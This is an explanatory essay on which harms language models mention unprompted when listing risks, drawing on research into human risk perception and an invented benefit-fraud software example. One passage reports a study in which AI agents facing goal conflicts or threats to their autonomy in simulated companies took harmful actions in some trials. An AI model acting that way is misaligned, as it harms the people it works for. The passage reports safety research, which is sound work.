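# Which harms AI models notice when they list risks unprompted

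## What does it mean for a model to make its own list of risks?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a large amount of writing, that produces text in response to a user's text. People now ask these models what could go wrong with a plan, a product or a request, and the models list harms that nobody specified in advance. The list depends partly on what the model has learned about the world and partly on which of those things it mentions without being asked about them specifically. If the lists consistently favour certain harms, such as dramatic ones or those common in rich English-speaking countries, many plans will overlook the same people.

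*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between hazards, harms and risks. A hazard is a possible source of trouble, a harm is the bad outcome itself, and a risk is the likelihood of that outcome together with its impact. For example, a swimming pool is a hazard, and the drowning of someone who cannot swim is a harm. Most "lists of risks" are lists of harms that don't state how likely each one is.

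*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) is a general catalogue of 21 risks in six areas, from discrimination to environmental damage. But it leaves out risks that depend on a specific application, and Derczynski and colleagues consider such catalogues too broad for judging a single deployment. Someone still has to list the risks of each deployment, and increasingly a model does it.

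### Open and cued questions

Open elicitation means asking a model what could go wrong without naming any harm, category or affected group, as in "What could go wrong if the city buys this software?" Cued elicitation means naming a harm or a group and asking the model to rate, confirm or discuss it, as in "How serious is the risk that the software discriminates against migrants?" A good answer to the cued question doesn't show whether the model would have raised discrimination by itself.

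Pollsters have long known that people answer differently when they are given a list of options. Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions* describes a survey taken after the 2008 US presidential election, which asked voters what one issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was listed among five options, 58% chose it, but only 35% of those who answered in their own words named it. Only 8% of those given the list gave an answer outside the five options, compared with 43% of those who answered freely. Listing an option therefore makes people more likely to choose it and less likely to mention anything else. Ferrario and Stantcheva, in *Eliciting People’s First-Order Concerns*, recommend open questions because such questions do not prompt people to think of options that were not on their minds.

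An open question can accidentally cue particular answers. Pew Research Center also found that people answering an open question are much more likely to mention topics raised by earlier closed questions. It makes sense to guard against this with models too, because a model's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation. For example, a user who pastes in a data-protection checklist and then asks "what could go wrong?" has cued privacy, and one who asks about "risks to vulnerable residents" has cued a particular group. A harm's salience is how readily it comes up without such cues, which researchers can measure by how often and how early models list it.

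### When models draw up such lists

The most visible occasion for such a list is the impact assessment, a document that sets out a system's likely benefits and risks and the steps planned against the risks. The European Union's AI Act makes systematic risk assessment compulsory for some uses of AI. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, report that teams already use language models to seed or pre-fill these documents, though there is little systematic evidence on whether that improves them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes research tools, such as AHA!, in which a model generates example harms for developers to think about. In ten workshops with 54 participants, Govers and colleagues compared teams with and without AI help. The help improved assessments of a chatbot companion but did little for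 assessments of a system that allocates kidneys for transplant, where specialist knowledge matters more. A city's welfare software may well be more like the kidney system in this respect.

A model also makes a less visible list of risks when a user asks for something that might hurt somebody and it has to decide whether to help. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, gives factors for weighing a possible harm. They include its probability, its severity, how many people it would affect and how vulnerable they are, whether Claude would be the direct cause, and whether the help would make any difference (it may not, if the information is freely available). The document mentions broad kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and societal ones, but leaves the model to identify the particular harms of each request. According to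 Anthropic, the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour, though that behaviour may fall short of it.

The remaining case is an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or an email account. An agent may have to foresee harms before it acts. *InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes this foresight an explicit step. Given a query, the model first lists possible harms, analyzes what each would lead to, and writes constraints meant to prevent them. It then responds using both the query and what it has written. One test placed models in simulated companies where they faced goal conflicts or threats to their autonomy. For Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, harmful actions fell from 7% of trials to 2% when the prompt asked for the list of harms, and to none after training on such lists. Ordinary safety training without the lists also reduced the rate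 to 2%, so the lists account for only part of the improvement.

### Knowing, mentioning, ranking and weighing

Studies of models and harm measure at least four different things, and people often mistake results about one for results about another. *Knowledge* of a harm means the model can describe or confirm it when a question names it. *Mention* means the harm appears in the model's answer to an open question. *Ranking* means the model places the harm above or below others, by order or by score. *Weight* means the harm changes what the model recommends or does.

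Knowing about a harm, mentioning it, ranking it and weighing it in a decision each need a separate test. Asking a model directly about a harm can show whether it knows about it, but only an open-ended question can show whether the model mentions the harm unprompted. A rating task measures ranking but not mentioning, because the researcher has supplied the items. To test weighing, a researcher has to look at decisions, for instance by adding a harm to a case and checking whether the model's recommendation changes.

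Any of the four can occur without the others. When asked directly, a model may explain fluently how paperwork deters people from claiming benefits they are entitled to, but never mention this when asked what could go wrong with a welfare system. It may also mention a harm in a final line of caveats without changing its recommendation.

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) shows how unevenly a model can mention risks. The model it tested acknowledged a risk in 85% of cases when a user's opening message disclosed past self-injury without suicidal intent, but in 27% when the message disclosed past suicidal thoughts. The model became more likely to acknowledge a risk as users disclosed more, so its early silence does not seem to be a simple inability to recognise danger. These figures measure only whether the model mentioned a risk,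 not how it would have answered a direct question about suicidal thoughts.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the whole distinction. Six models and a group of lay people read short moral scenarios, identified the morally relevant features, weighted each one, gave reasons and reached a conclusion. Other people, nearly 600 in each of two experiments, then compared the answers in pairs without being told to judge only the verdict. In the first experiment, which used twelve scenarios from published collections, four of the six models beat the lay people at identifying relevant features. The second used twelve new scenarios, with morally loaded words removed and irrelevant details added. Three of the six models did worse than the lay people at identifying relevant features and two did worse at weighting them, but none did measurably worse at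 reaching a clear conclusion. A model's verdict can therefore look competent even when its list of relevant features is poorer. The evidence is limited because developers have since replaced all six models, the scenarios were mostly interpersonal, and differences in style may have swayed the judges.

Newer models seem more consistent. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight models from 2026 a thousand scenarios, each in a clean version and in versions cluttered with emotional anecdotes, irrelevant details or old chat logs. They asked the models to list all the morally relevant features, then scored how similar the lists were in meaning. Clutter often changed how many features a model listed, but the content changed little. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated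 scenarios.

That result is reassuring about distraction, but it is weaker evidence about omission. The method compares a model only with itself, so a model that left institutional harms out of every list would score as perfectly stable. The researchers concede that generic, template-like answers would also pass. They also pooled three answers per scenario before making comparisons, which can hide omissions in the single answer a user normally sees.

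### Three contrasts between harms

To ask whether lists lean, one needs to say in which directions they might. Three contrasts recur in the discussion of what gets overlooked.

Vivid and diffuse harms differ in how they appear. A vivid harm is concrete, sudden and easy to picture, often with an identifiable victim. A diffuse harm is spread thinly over many people or a long time, with no single striking event.

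Individual and structural harms differ in what causes them, not in how many people they affect. An individual harm is caused by a wrongdoer, such as someone who steals, lies or threatens. A structural harm comes from rules, institutions or many actions combined, without any single person having done wrong.

The last contrast is between harms in Western settings and harms elsewhere. A setting is Western if the people harmed live in North America, western Europe, Australia or New Zealand. This division is crude because it groups Seoul with rural Malawi, but most criticism of AI models uses it.

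Each contrast concerns a different property, so a harm's place on one does not determine its place on the others. When a dam bursts after decades of underfunded maintenance, the harm is vivid but its causes are structural. A single wrongdoer can also cause diffuse harm, as when a shopkeeper short-changes every customer by a penny. Either could happen in Leeds or in Lagos. The properties do often occur together, and many structural harms are also diffuse. Anyone checking a list therefore has to score the contrasts separately, or a preference for vivid harms will be mistaken for a failure to notice institutional causes.

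### An illustration: software that flags benefit fraud

Suppose a city in western Europe pays benefits to 50,000 people and buys a system that flags claims as possibly fraudulent. The city, the harms and all the numbers are invented. Here are six things that could plausibly go wrong.

| Harm | How it presents | What produces it | Setting | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An investigator demands bribes to close flagged cases | Vivid | Individual | Western | 20 |
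| Payments stop automatically after a flag, and wrongly flagged tenants are evicted | Vivid | Structural | Western | 150 |
| An employee of the supplier secretly sells all claimants' records, which brings years of scam calls | Diffuse | Individual | Western | 50,000 |
| Every claimant must prove their income again each quarter, and some entitled people give up | Diffuse | Structural | Western | 50,000 |
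| Claimants with suspended payments send less money to relatives in Senegal and Bangladesh, who slowly cut back on food and schooling | Diffuse | Structural | Other | 3,000 |
| An interpreter passes a refugee's file to the government she fled, and its police arrest her brother | Vivid | Individual | Other | 1 |

Take any two of the contrasts, and all four combinations of them occur somewhere in the table.

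Suppose an official asks a model for the three main risks and gets the bribes, the evictions and the arrest. All three are accurate, serious and vivid, and the list looks balanced, with one structural harm and one outside the West. But together they affect only 171 of the roughly 53,000 people whom the system harms in some way, about 0.3%. The list omits the 3,000 relatives abroad and the paperwork that every claimant has to do.

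Ranking harms by severity rather than by the number of people affected would be defensible. Losing a home is far worse than losing an afternoon to forms, and a thoughtful official might look at all six harms and pick the same three. But the official can't tell from the three-item list whether the model judged the paperwork minor or never produced it. Paperwork is also a recognised kind of harm, since one of the catalogues that Derczynski and colleagues reproduce has a heading for increased labour, right beside one for the loss of a service or benefit. (Which catalogue, if any, a list should match is a separate problem.) Asking for more than three items would help, but short lists are common. The training examples that Kim and colleagues used averaged 2.4 harms per query.

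### Why a missing harm matters more than a misjudged one

A reader can notice that a harm has been given too little weight and correct it only if the harm is on the list. In *InvThink*, only harms in *H* get analyses and constraints. Similarly, a team writing an impact assessment plans mitigations for the risks it has written down. A tenants' union that reads the published assessment can dispute the figure for evictions, but there is no line about relatives abroad for it to dispute.

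The people a model's list leaves out often have little chance to object, because they are not in the conversation where the model writes it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a study of publicly reported incidents, found that most incidents harmed people who were not using the system.

Readers do not reliably make up for the gaps either. A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to break a failure down into branches of possible causes. *Fault trees* (1978) found in psychological experiments that people were "quite insensitive" to what the researchers had left out of such a diagram. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) examined a related effect, in which people do not move the full probability of the missing causes into the branch marked "all other". On that evidence, a model that ends its list with "other risks may also apply" does very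 little to protect its reader.

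## Which dangers do people notice, and which do they overlook?

In the 1970s, psychologists, mostly in the United States, began measuring how ordinary people judge dangers. They asked people to guess death tolls, rate how risky things are, and later give money to victims. Language models learn from what people write, so this research may help predict which harms a model will list.

### Guessing how many people die

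Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people in Oregon about 41 causes of death. In their first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation with well-informed members, chose the likelier cause of death in each of 106 pairs and estimated how many times likelier it was. Stroke killed 85% more Americans than all accidents together, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke. On average, the students thought accidents were 25 times as common. People could generally pick the right cause when it was at least twice as common as the other, but their ratios were often far off.

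In another experiment, researchers asked 74 students to estimate the number of deaths per year. To give one group a sense of scale, the researchers told them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year. Here are some of that group's average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers), next to the official figures.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Students' estimate |
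|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Fire | 7,380 | 3,814 |
| Drowning | 7,380 | 1,989 |
| Accidental falls | 17,425 | 2,585 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

The students overestimated deaths from causes that kill fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated deaths from more common causes. They also gave very different estimates for causes that kill about equally often. Their estimate for tornadoes was more than five times their estimate for lightning, although lightning killed slightly more people, and they estimated more than three times as many deaths from homicide as from accidental falls.

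These students estimated homicide deaths at less than half the true number, though later writers often say that people overestimate them. Their estimate was high only in comparison with their estimates for other causes that are about as common. Lichtenstein and colleagues observed that the causes with relatively high estimates, such as botulism, tornadoes, floods and homicide, were sensational, while those with relatively low estimates, such as asthma, diabetes and stroke, were "quiet killers".

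The researchers then tried to correct the second error. They told new students that people overestimate deaths that are easy to imagine, easy to remember or widely publicised, and asked them not to let this affect their answers. These students did no better than students who weren't warned. In another attempt, students tried to improve on earlier participants' wrong answers. Those who had read an explanation of the error improved 53.8% of the answers on average, compared with 52.4% for those who hadn't.

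### How availability works

The explanation that Lichtenstein and colleagues favoured was the availability heuristic, a rule of thumb that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described a few years earlier. Suppose a pollster asks a man how many people die in house fires. He does not know the statistics, so his judgement goes roughly like this:

1. He tries to remember or imagine people dying in house fires.
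2. Examples come to mind easily or with effort.
3. He treats that ease as a sign of how common such deaths are, and answers accordingly.

Judging how common an event is by how easily it comes to mind usually works, because people come across common events more often and so remember more of them. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes an event easy to recall. A fire on the evening news or in the next street will raise a person's estimate of how common fires are, even though fires are no more common than before. The same person may remember nothing similar about diabetes, which usually kills people without attracting attention.

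Listing dangers depends on recall even more directly than guessing death tolls does. Every participant in the experiments had to write a number next to diabetes because it was printed on the sheet, but someone making a list from memory can leave diabetes out.

### What newspapers report

News coverage may make some deaths easier to recall than others. Lichtenstein and colleagues counted the deaths reported in 184 days of their local daily newspaper. Nineteen of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer, never appeared. The newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides and gave homicides 15 times as much space, although suicide killed more people.

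Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic examined newspaper coverage further in a 1979 companion study. According to a passage from the study in *Charting Death*, an online project on the same subject, newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on all diseases together, and the homicide articles were more than twice as long as those on deaths from disease or accident. In the mortality figures that Lichtenstein and colleagues used, disease killed about 92 times as many people as homicide.

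Recent coverage looks much the same. Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, divided each cause's share of articles in the *New York Times* by its share of deaths. Homicide's share of articles was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism the ratio was more than 18,000, which is possible only because terrorism caused a tiny fraction of deaths. Heart disease and stroke were among the most under-reported causes. The *Mortality risks blog* from CSSLab, a University of Pennsylvania research group, describes a study by Calvin Isch that also found too much coverage of sensational risks and too little of chronic illness.

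It is much less clear whether readers absorb this imbalance. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched 816 articles for studies that repeated the Oregon work and measured both media coverage and people's estimates, and found only two, one from Germany and one from Switzerland. Pachur classed 22 causes of death as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, left out two that fitted neither group, and checked whether the media and the public ranked the dramatic ones too high.

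The media over-represented dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people's estimates showed the same bias only in the American data from 1978. Those results were about eight times as probable if drama affected people's rankings as if it did not, which statisticians consider moderate evidence. The German and Swiss results were nearly five times as probable if drama made no difference. In all three countries, people's estimates followed the deaths they could recall among their friends, relatives and acquaintances. Pachur suggests that people discount what they have seen in the news when they have a better sample.

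Pachur compared only the order in which people ranked the causes, so the analysis could have missed errors in the size of their estimates. It also doesn't cover how frightening or serious a danger feels. Still, it leaves the claim about newspapers much better supported than the more famous claim about their readers.

### What makes a hazard feel risky

People mean more by "risk" than the number of deaths. The psychometric paradigm is the research programme that explains perceived risk by rated qualities of a hazard, such as dread and unfamiliarity. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues began it in 1978 with a study of 30 activities and technologies, ranging from swimming to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated that study with 83 Americans whom they recruited online. Participants in both studies rated every activity from 1 to 7 on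 nine scales:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- how far skill or care can prevent the harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

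These ratings overlap. *Rating the Risks*, an early report from this research programme, notes that people usually considered voluntary risks to be well known and controllable too. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many overlapping ratings with a few underlying scores. With two factors, the rating *r* of hazard *h* on scale *j* is approximately

*r*(*h*, *j*) ≈ *a*(*j*) × *D*(*h*) + *b*(*j*) × *U*(*h*)

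once each scale has been standardised to the same average and spread. *D* and *U* are the hazard's scores on the two factors. The numbers *a* and *b*, called loadings, show how strongly each scale reflects each factor. The method picks the scores and loadings that leave as little of the variation in the ratings unexplained as possible. It then rotates the two axes so that each scale loads mainly on one of them, and the researchers name each factor after the scales that load on it.

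In 1978, one factor, "dread", combined deaths in large numbers, certain death and gut-level fear. The other, "unknown risk", covered risks that were new, delayed, involuntary and poorly understood. Fox-Glassman and Weber found the same two factors in data they collected in 2013. By then, dread had more influence on perceived risk and depended more on whether people had chosen the risk and could control it.

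In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic mapped 81 hazards by their scores on the two factors. Nuclear reactor accidents were high on both. Handguns scored high on dread, but people thought they understood the danger. Microwave ovens were unfamiliar but not dreaded, and bicycles and home swimming pools were low on both factors. A hazard's position doesn't depend only on the technology. X-rays and nuclear power both involve radiation, but the participants in *Rating the Risks* considered X-rays more voluntary, more familiar, less dreaded and less likely to kill than nuclear power.

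*Rating the Risks* also compared lay people with experts. The experts' ratings of risk followed the annual number of deaths so closely that they seem to have treated the two as the same thing. The ratings of League members and students were almost perfectly predictable from dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. Nuclear power shows why disastrous years matter. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from it if the next year were a disastrous one, whereas an official safety study put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. (Whether lay people are wrong to count more than deaths is a matter of dispute.)

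Dread is fairly close to vividness, but unknown risk complicates the idea that people overlook diffuse harms. A delayed harm can worry people a great deal if it is also new and involuntary. This research suggests that the delayed harms people worry little about are likely to be the old, familiar ones. However, the people who rated overall risk were told to consider the risk of dying, so their ratings could not have captured harms such as losing benefits or being treated unfairly.

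### How societies turn some risks up and others down

The research so far has studied individuals answering questionnaires. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wanted to explain why some events that do little physical damage have enormous consequences. They took the metaphor of amplification from communications engineering, where each transmitter strengthens some signals, weakens others and passes the result on. Scientists, public agencies, journalists, campaigners and groups of friends do the same with information about a risk.

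In their account, amplification happens in two stages. The first is the flow of information. A risk seems larger to people when coverage is heavy, experts disagree in public, or the story is dramatic or carries powerful symbols such as a mushroom cloud. The second stage is society's response. People interpret the news using rules of thumb and their group's values, political movements take up the issue, and a place or technology may acquire a lasting stigma. People also ask what an event implies about the future. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because everyone understands trains, while a small reactor accident suggests that nobody is in control.

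The response then has effects of its own. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was unlikely to kill anyone through radiation, according to Kasperson and colleagues, but it devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation and more public opposition to nuclear power. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, French producers of the same cheese expected to benefit, but worldwide consumption of Vacherin fell by more than 25%.

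The same process can lead people to pay little attention to a serious risk. The paper's examples of this attenuation are indoor radon (a natural radioactive gas), smoking, driving without a seat belt, and cancer-causing mould toxins in peanut butter.

One of their cases resembles the problem of an incomplete list. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a pesticide, at a time when Americans were very worried about chemicals in their food and water. That concern shaped which harms the agency's experts put forward. They concentrated on food and water, although they knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure. Politicians, journalists and the public therefore heard about contaminated food and water from the start, but not about exposure through the air.

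Kasperson and colleagues offered a framework to guide research and said they could not yet predict which risks would grow and which would fade. Pachur's analysis undermines one of their supporting claims, that people's estimates of how many people die from each cause follow media coverage. Their broader point about public attention does not depend on that claim, since newspapers can determine what people talk about without changing those estimates.

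### One victim and many

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more help to one described person than to a statistically described group in equal need. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported the best-known experiments in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007). They paid people five dollars to fill in a survey, then gave them a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some participants read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and others read statistics about millions of hungry people in Africa. Participants gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the statistics.

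Small and her colleagues also told some participants about the effect before asking for money. Gifts for Rokia fell to $1.36 while gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed, so people became more consistent mainly by giving Rokia less. In another experiment, the researchers put the statistics alongside Rokia's story, and donations fell from $2.38 to $1.43.

Researchers compare such results across studies with an effect size called *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group vary:

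*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose people who read about one child give $2.20 on average, people who read statistics give $2.00, and the standard deviation is $2. Then *d* is 0.20 / 2, or 0.10. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If donations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the first group gives more than one from the second about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

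In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined the available experiments in a meta-analysis and found an effect of about 0.10 for a single identified victim. When the identified victims were a group, the effect was close to zero.

Maximilian Maier and colleagues later reanalysed that collection and found signs of publication bias, which arises when journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones. They also repeated two of the 2007 experiments in a preregistered study of 1,004 people and found no identifiable victim effect. However, their participants made hypothetical donations, while the original participants gave real money. An effect as large as the original now looks unlikely, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect of 0.10, which takes roughly 1,600 people in each group to detect reliably.

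Maier and colleagues thought their participants were insensitive to the number of victims. That fits an older idea called psychophysical numbing, according to which each additional victim adds less concern than the one before. The name comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical quantities. For example, lighting a candle makes a bigger difference in a dark room than in a bright one. Concern can be modeled as proportional to *N* to the power *b*, where *N* is the number of victims and *b* is less than 1. If *b* were 0.5, ten thousand victims would arouse only a hundred times as much concern as one.

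David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested this in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997). They asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk from the disease, and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk. People wanted about eleven times as many lives saved for the same money, as if each life counted for less when more people were at risk. The curve with *b* at 0.5 predicts a smaller change in the same direction: saving 9,000 out of 15,000 people would relieve as much concern as saving about 46,000 out of 290,000.

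### What to expect in a list of harms

If lists of harms follow these patterns, dramatic and frightening harms should appear early and often, as should harms the news has covered heavily. Familiar harms that build up slowly should come late or not at all. The number of people affected should have less influence on the list than it would in a simple count. For the city's fraud-detection software, harms like the arrest of the refugee's brother and the evictions should appear at the top. The quarterly paperwork is most likely to be left out, even though it affects all 50,000 claimants.

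Whether a model will list the stolen records is harder to predict. The theft harms the same 50,000 people just as diffusely as the paperwork does. But the claimants did not choose the risk and cannot control it, they may not find out for years, and journalists like to cover data breaches. The psychometric research gives reasons to expect a model to list this harm, so a model could mention it every time and still overlook the paperwork.

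The identifiable victim effect supports only a weak prediction about which harms get noticed, because it is small at best and concerns how people divide help among victims they have been told about. Researchers have since given language models the same choice.

Nearly all the participants in these studies responded to something the researchers showed them, whether a cause of death, a technology or a charity appeal. None of the experiments asked people to write down what could go wrong with a plan. The newspaper counts come closest to measuring what people mention unprompted, because reporters and editors chose which deaths to cover, and these counts show the largest and most consistent skew. But journalists look for what is new and unusual, and Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* reasonably points out that nobody should expect coverage to match the death statistics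 exactly. An official who asks what could go wrong with a welfare system also needs to know about the ordinary harms.

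## Does a worldview decide which dangers count?

Psychometric research explains fairly well why people on average dread a reactor accident more than a bicycle ride, but not why two neighbours who read the same newspaper disagree about nuclear power. According to the cultural theory of risk, such disagreements arise because people select dangers to fear in ways that support their preferred form of social life. If language models have absorbed such a preference from their training, it could affect which harms they list.

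### How a group chooses its dangers

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed the theory in *Risk and Culture* (1982), a book partly about why Americans had suddenly become so afraid of pollution. Their starting point was that there are far more dangers than anyone can keep in mind, so nobody can add up the total risk they face. Every society therefore attends to some dangers and neglects others.

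The rest of the argument is that people who believe an activity harms everyone feel entitled to restrict it and to condemn whoever does it. If the members of a strict religious community believe that adultery brings floods, they have a reason to keep the rules and watch their neighbours, which helps to hold the community together. A belief that their own feasts spread disease would weaken the community. So people tend to take a danger seriously if they can blame it on those who defy their way of life, and to play it down if they would have to blame themselves.

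In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan notes that the ancient Israelites expected fever, blight and mildew if they disobeyed God. He suggests that a group with similar leanings in Manhattan today might instead blame floods on industry and excessive consumption.

The dangers in this argument can be real. Pollution can kill people and still be prominent because of what it implies about big companies. Douglas looked at her own society as she would a foreign one, and asked what a group needs in order to stay together. As a reviewer in The New York Review of Books pointed out, she was not claiming that stupid people rank their fears wrongly.

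### Grid and group

The theory classifies ways of life by two properties to predict who will fear what. *Group* is how strongly people belong to a bounded unit whose decisions bind them. *Grid* is how much rules and roles imposed from outside determine what each person may do. A soldier's life is high in both, and a self-employed market trader's is low in both.

*Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks* (Marris, Langford and O'Riordan, 1996) describes the four combinations of group and grid. When both are high, people hold ranks in a hierarchy they believe benefits everyone, so they trust its officials and experts. When group is high and grid is low, people are closely bound to one another but position gives nobody authority, so they distrust anyone who accumulates power. When both are low, everything is negotiable and people resent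 interference. When group is low and grid is high, people live under rules they had no part in making and see themselves as outsiders.

| Worldview | Group | Grid | Dangers it should stress | Possible worry about the city's fraud software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Strong | High | Crime and other threats to social order | Cheats escape, and people lose respect for the rules |
| Egalitarianism | Strong | Low | Pollution and irreversible disasters caused by powerful institutions, especially when the harm falls unfairly | A company's secret software costs poor tenants their homes |
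| Individualism | Weak | Low | Regulation of business and other limits on free dealing | Officials pry into people's finances and demand more forms |
| Fatalism | Weak | High | None in particular, because precautions seem futile | Claimants will suffer whatever the city does |

The last column is only an illustration, but it shows how easily a worldview could affect a list. The six harms imagined earlier for this city do not include fraud that the software fails to catch, which a hierarchist might have put first.

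### How much worldviews explain

Karl Dake, a doctoral student of Wildavsky's, made the first questionnaire. He used answers to a survey of people in San Francisco and Oakland to put together sets of statements for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism, and he added fatalism later. For example, a hierarchist is expected to agree that the police may listen in on phone calls when investigating crime, and a fatalist that "cooperating with others rarely works". Dake reported promising correlations between people's scores and their worries, and other researchers took the questionnaire to Europe.

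Those researchers wanted to know how much of the variation in people's ratings of a risk the worldview scores could explain. To find out, one guesses each person's rating twice, first from the average rating alone and then with the help of the scores. The share of variance explained is

*R*² = 1 − (squared errors with worldview scores) / (squared errors without them)

It is 0 if the scores do not help at all and 1 if they predict every rating exactly.

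In *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (1998) estimated that worldviews explained about 5% of the variation in risk ratings in the mainly European studies he surveyed. For a single worldview score, that means a correlation of about 0.22. If the scores and the ratings both follow bell curves, someone in the more egalitarian half of the population has about a 57% chance of being in the more worried half, compared with 50% if egalitarianism made no difference.

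To check whether the scales worked less well outside the United States, Sjöberg gave the original versions to members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris gave a French translation to a representative national sample in *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France* (1998). Marris and her colleagues surveyed people in Norfolk, England.

| Study | People | Variance explained by worldviews | Variance explained by something else |
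|---|---|---|---|
| Sjöberg | 141 | On average, 9.3% for concern about social problems and 3.4% for risk ratings | Political attitudes: 7.1% and 2.7% |
| Brenot and colleagues | 1,022 | 6.3% at most | Gender, age, class and similar facts: 7.8% at most |
| Marris and colleagues | 201 | 14% at most | Psychometric ratings such as dread: up to 50% |

Sjöberg's conclusion was that cultural theory "simply is wrong".

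Sjöberg calculated that correcting for unreliable scales would raise the 5% only to 7%, so blaming crude questionnaires, as some of the theory's defenders do, helps their case very little. They have a better objection to the comparison with psychometric ratings, which is that someone who says nuclear power fills them with dread has nearly said how risky they think it is, whereas a question about taxing the rich does not mention nuclear power. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1998) make a similar point in *A Quantitative Test of the Cultural Theory of Risk Perceptions*.

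They also argue that the pattern of the correlations matters more than their size. In France, Brenot and colleagues calculated 80 correlations between worldviews and perceived risks to oneself or one's family. Twenty-four were large enough to have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising by accident, and chance alone should have produced fewer than one that large in the whole set. People who favored hierarchy tended to worry more about terrorism and city crime, and egalitarians about radioactive waste and chemical plants, as the theory predicts. But individualism was related to almost nothing, and egalitarians were also more worried about AIDS and smoking, which is harder to explain. Sjöberg suspected that weak correlations like these might reflect differences in gender or education. Such differences cannot fully explain the correlations, because worldviews still improved the predictions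 for 16 of the 20 risks after Brenot and colleagues had allowed for them.

Another defence is that risk ratings are the wrong thing to predict. *Cultural Theory and Risk*, a review of the field, treats judgements about danger as part of a wider debate about justice, blame and liability. Brenot and colleagues observed that worldviews predict which policies people favour better than they predict how risky people think something is. In Sjöberg's own data, the five concerns that worldviews explained best included poverty, racial injustice and restrictions on civil liberties, and none of the five was about technology. This is relevant to anyone asking what could go wrong with a welfare system. However, some of this success is circular. Egalitarianism correlated at 0.59 with concern about racial injustice, but one of the statements Dake used to measure egalitarianism is that racial injustice is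 a very serious problem.

On these figures, a worldview nudges people's ratings of most risks and does not decide them.

### Cultural cognition

Dake's questionnaire also lets people score high on rival worldviews. Marris and her colleagues could assign only 32% of 129 Norwich residents clearly to one of the four types. This is a problem for the theory, which makes no definite prediction about what someone who scores high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism will fear.

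Kahan and his colleagues therefore replaced the four scales with two. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and measures grid, and the other runs from individualism to communitarianism and measures group. Agreeing with a statement at one end of a scale moves a person away from the other end, so each person has a single position on the map. Kahan calls this approach cultural cognition. It adds psychological mechanisms to the theory, such as people's wish to stay well regarded by others who share their values.

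This version omits fatalism. Kahan doubts that fatalism is a way of life, and thinks that people who combine fixed roles with a dislike of outside interference look more like the cowboy in the Marlboro advertisements. The cowboy runs his ranch strictly, dismisses warnings about the methane from his cattle and worries about sexual deviance.

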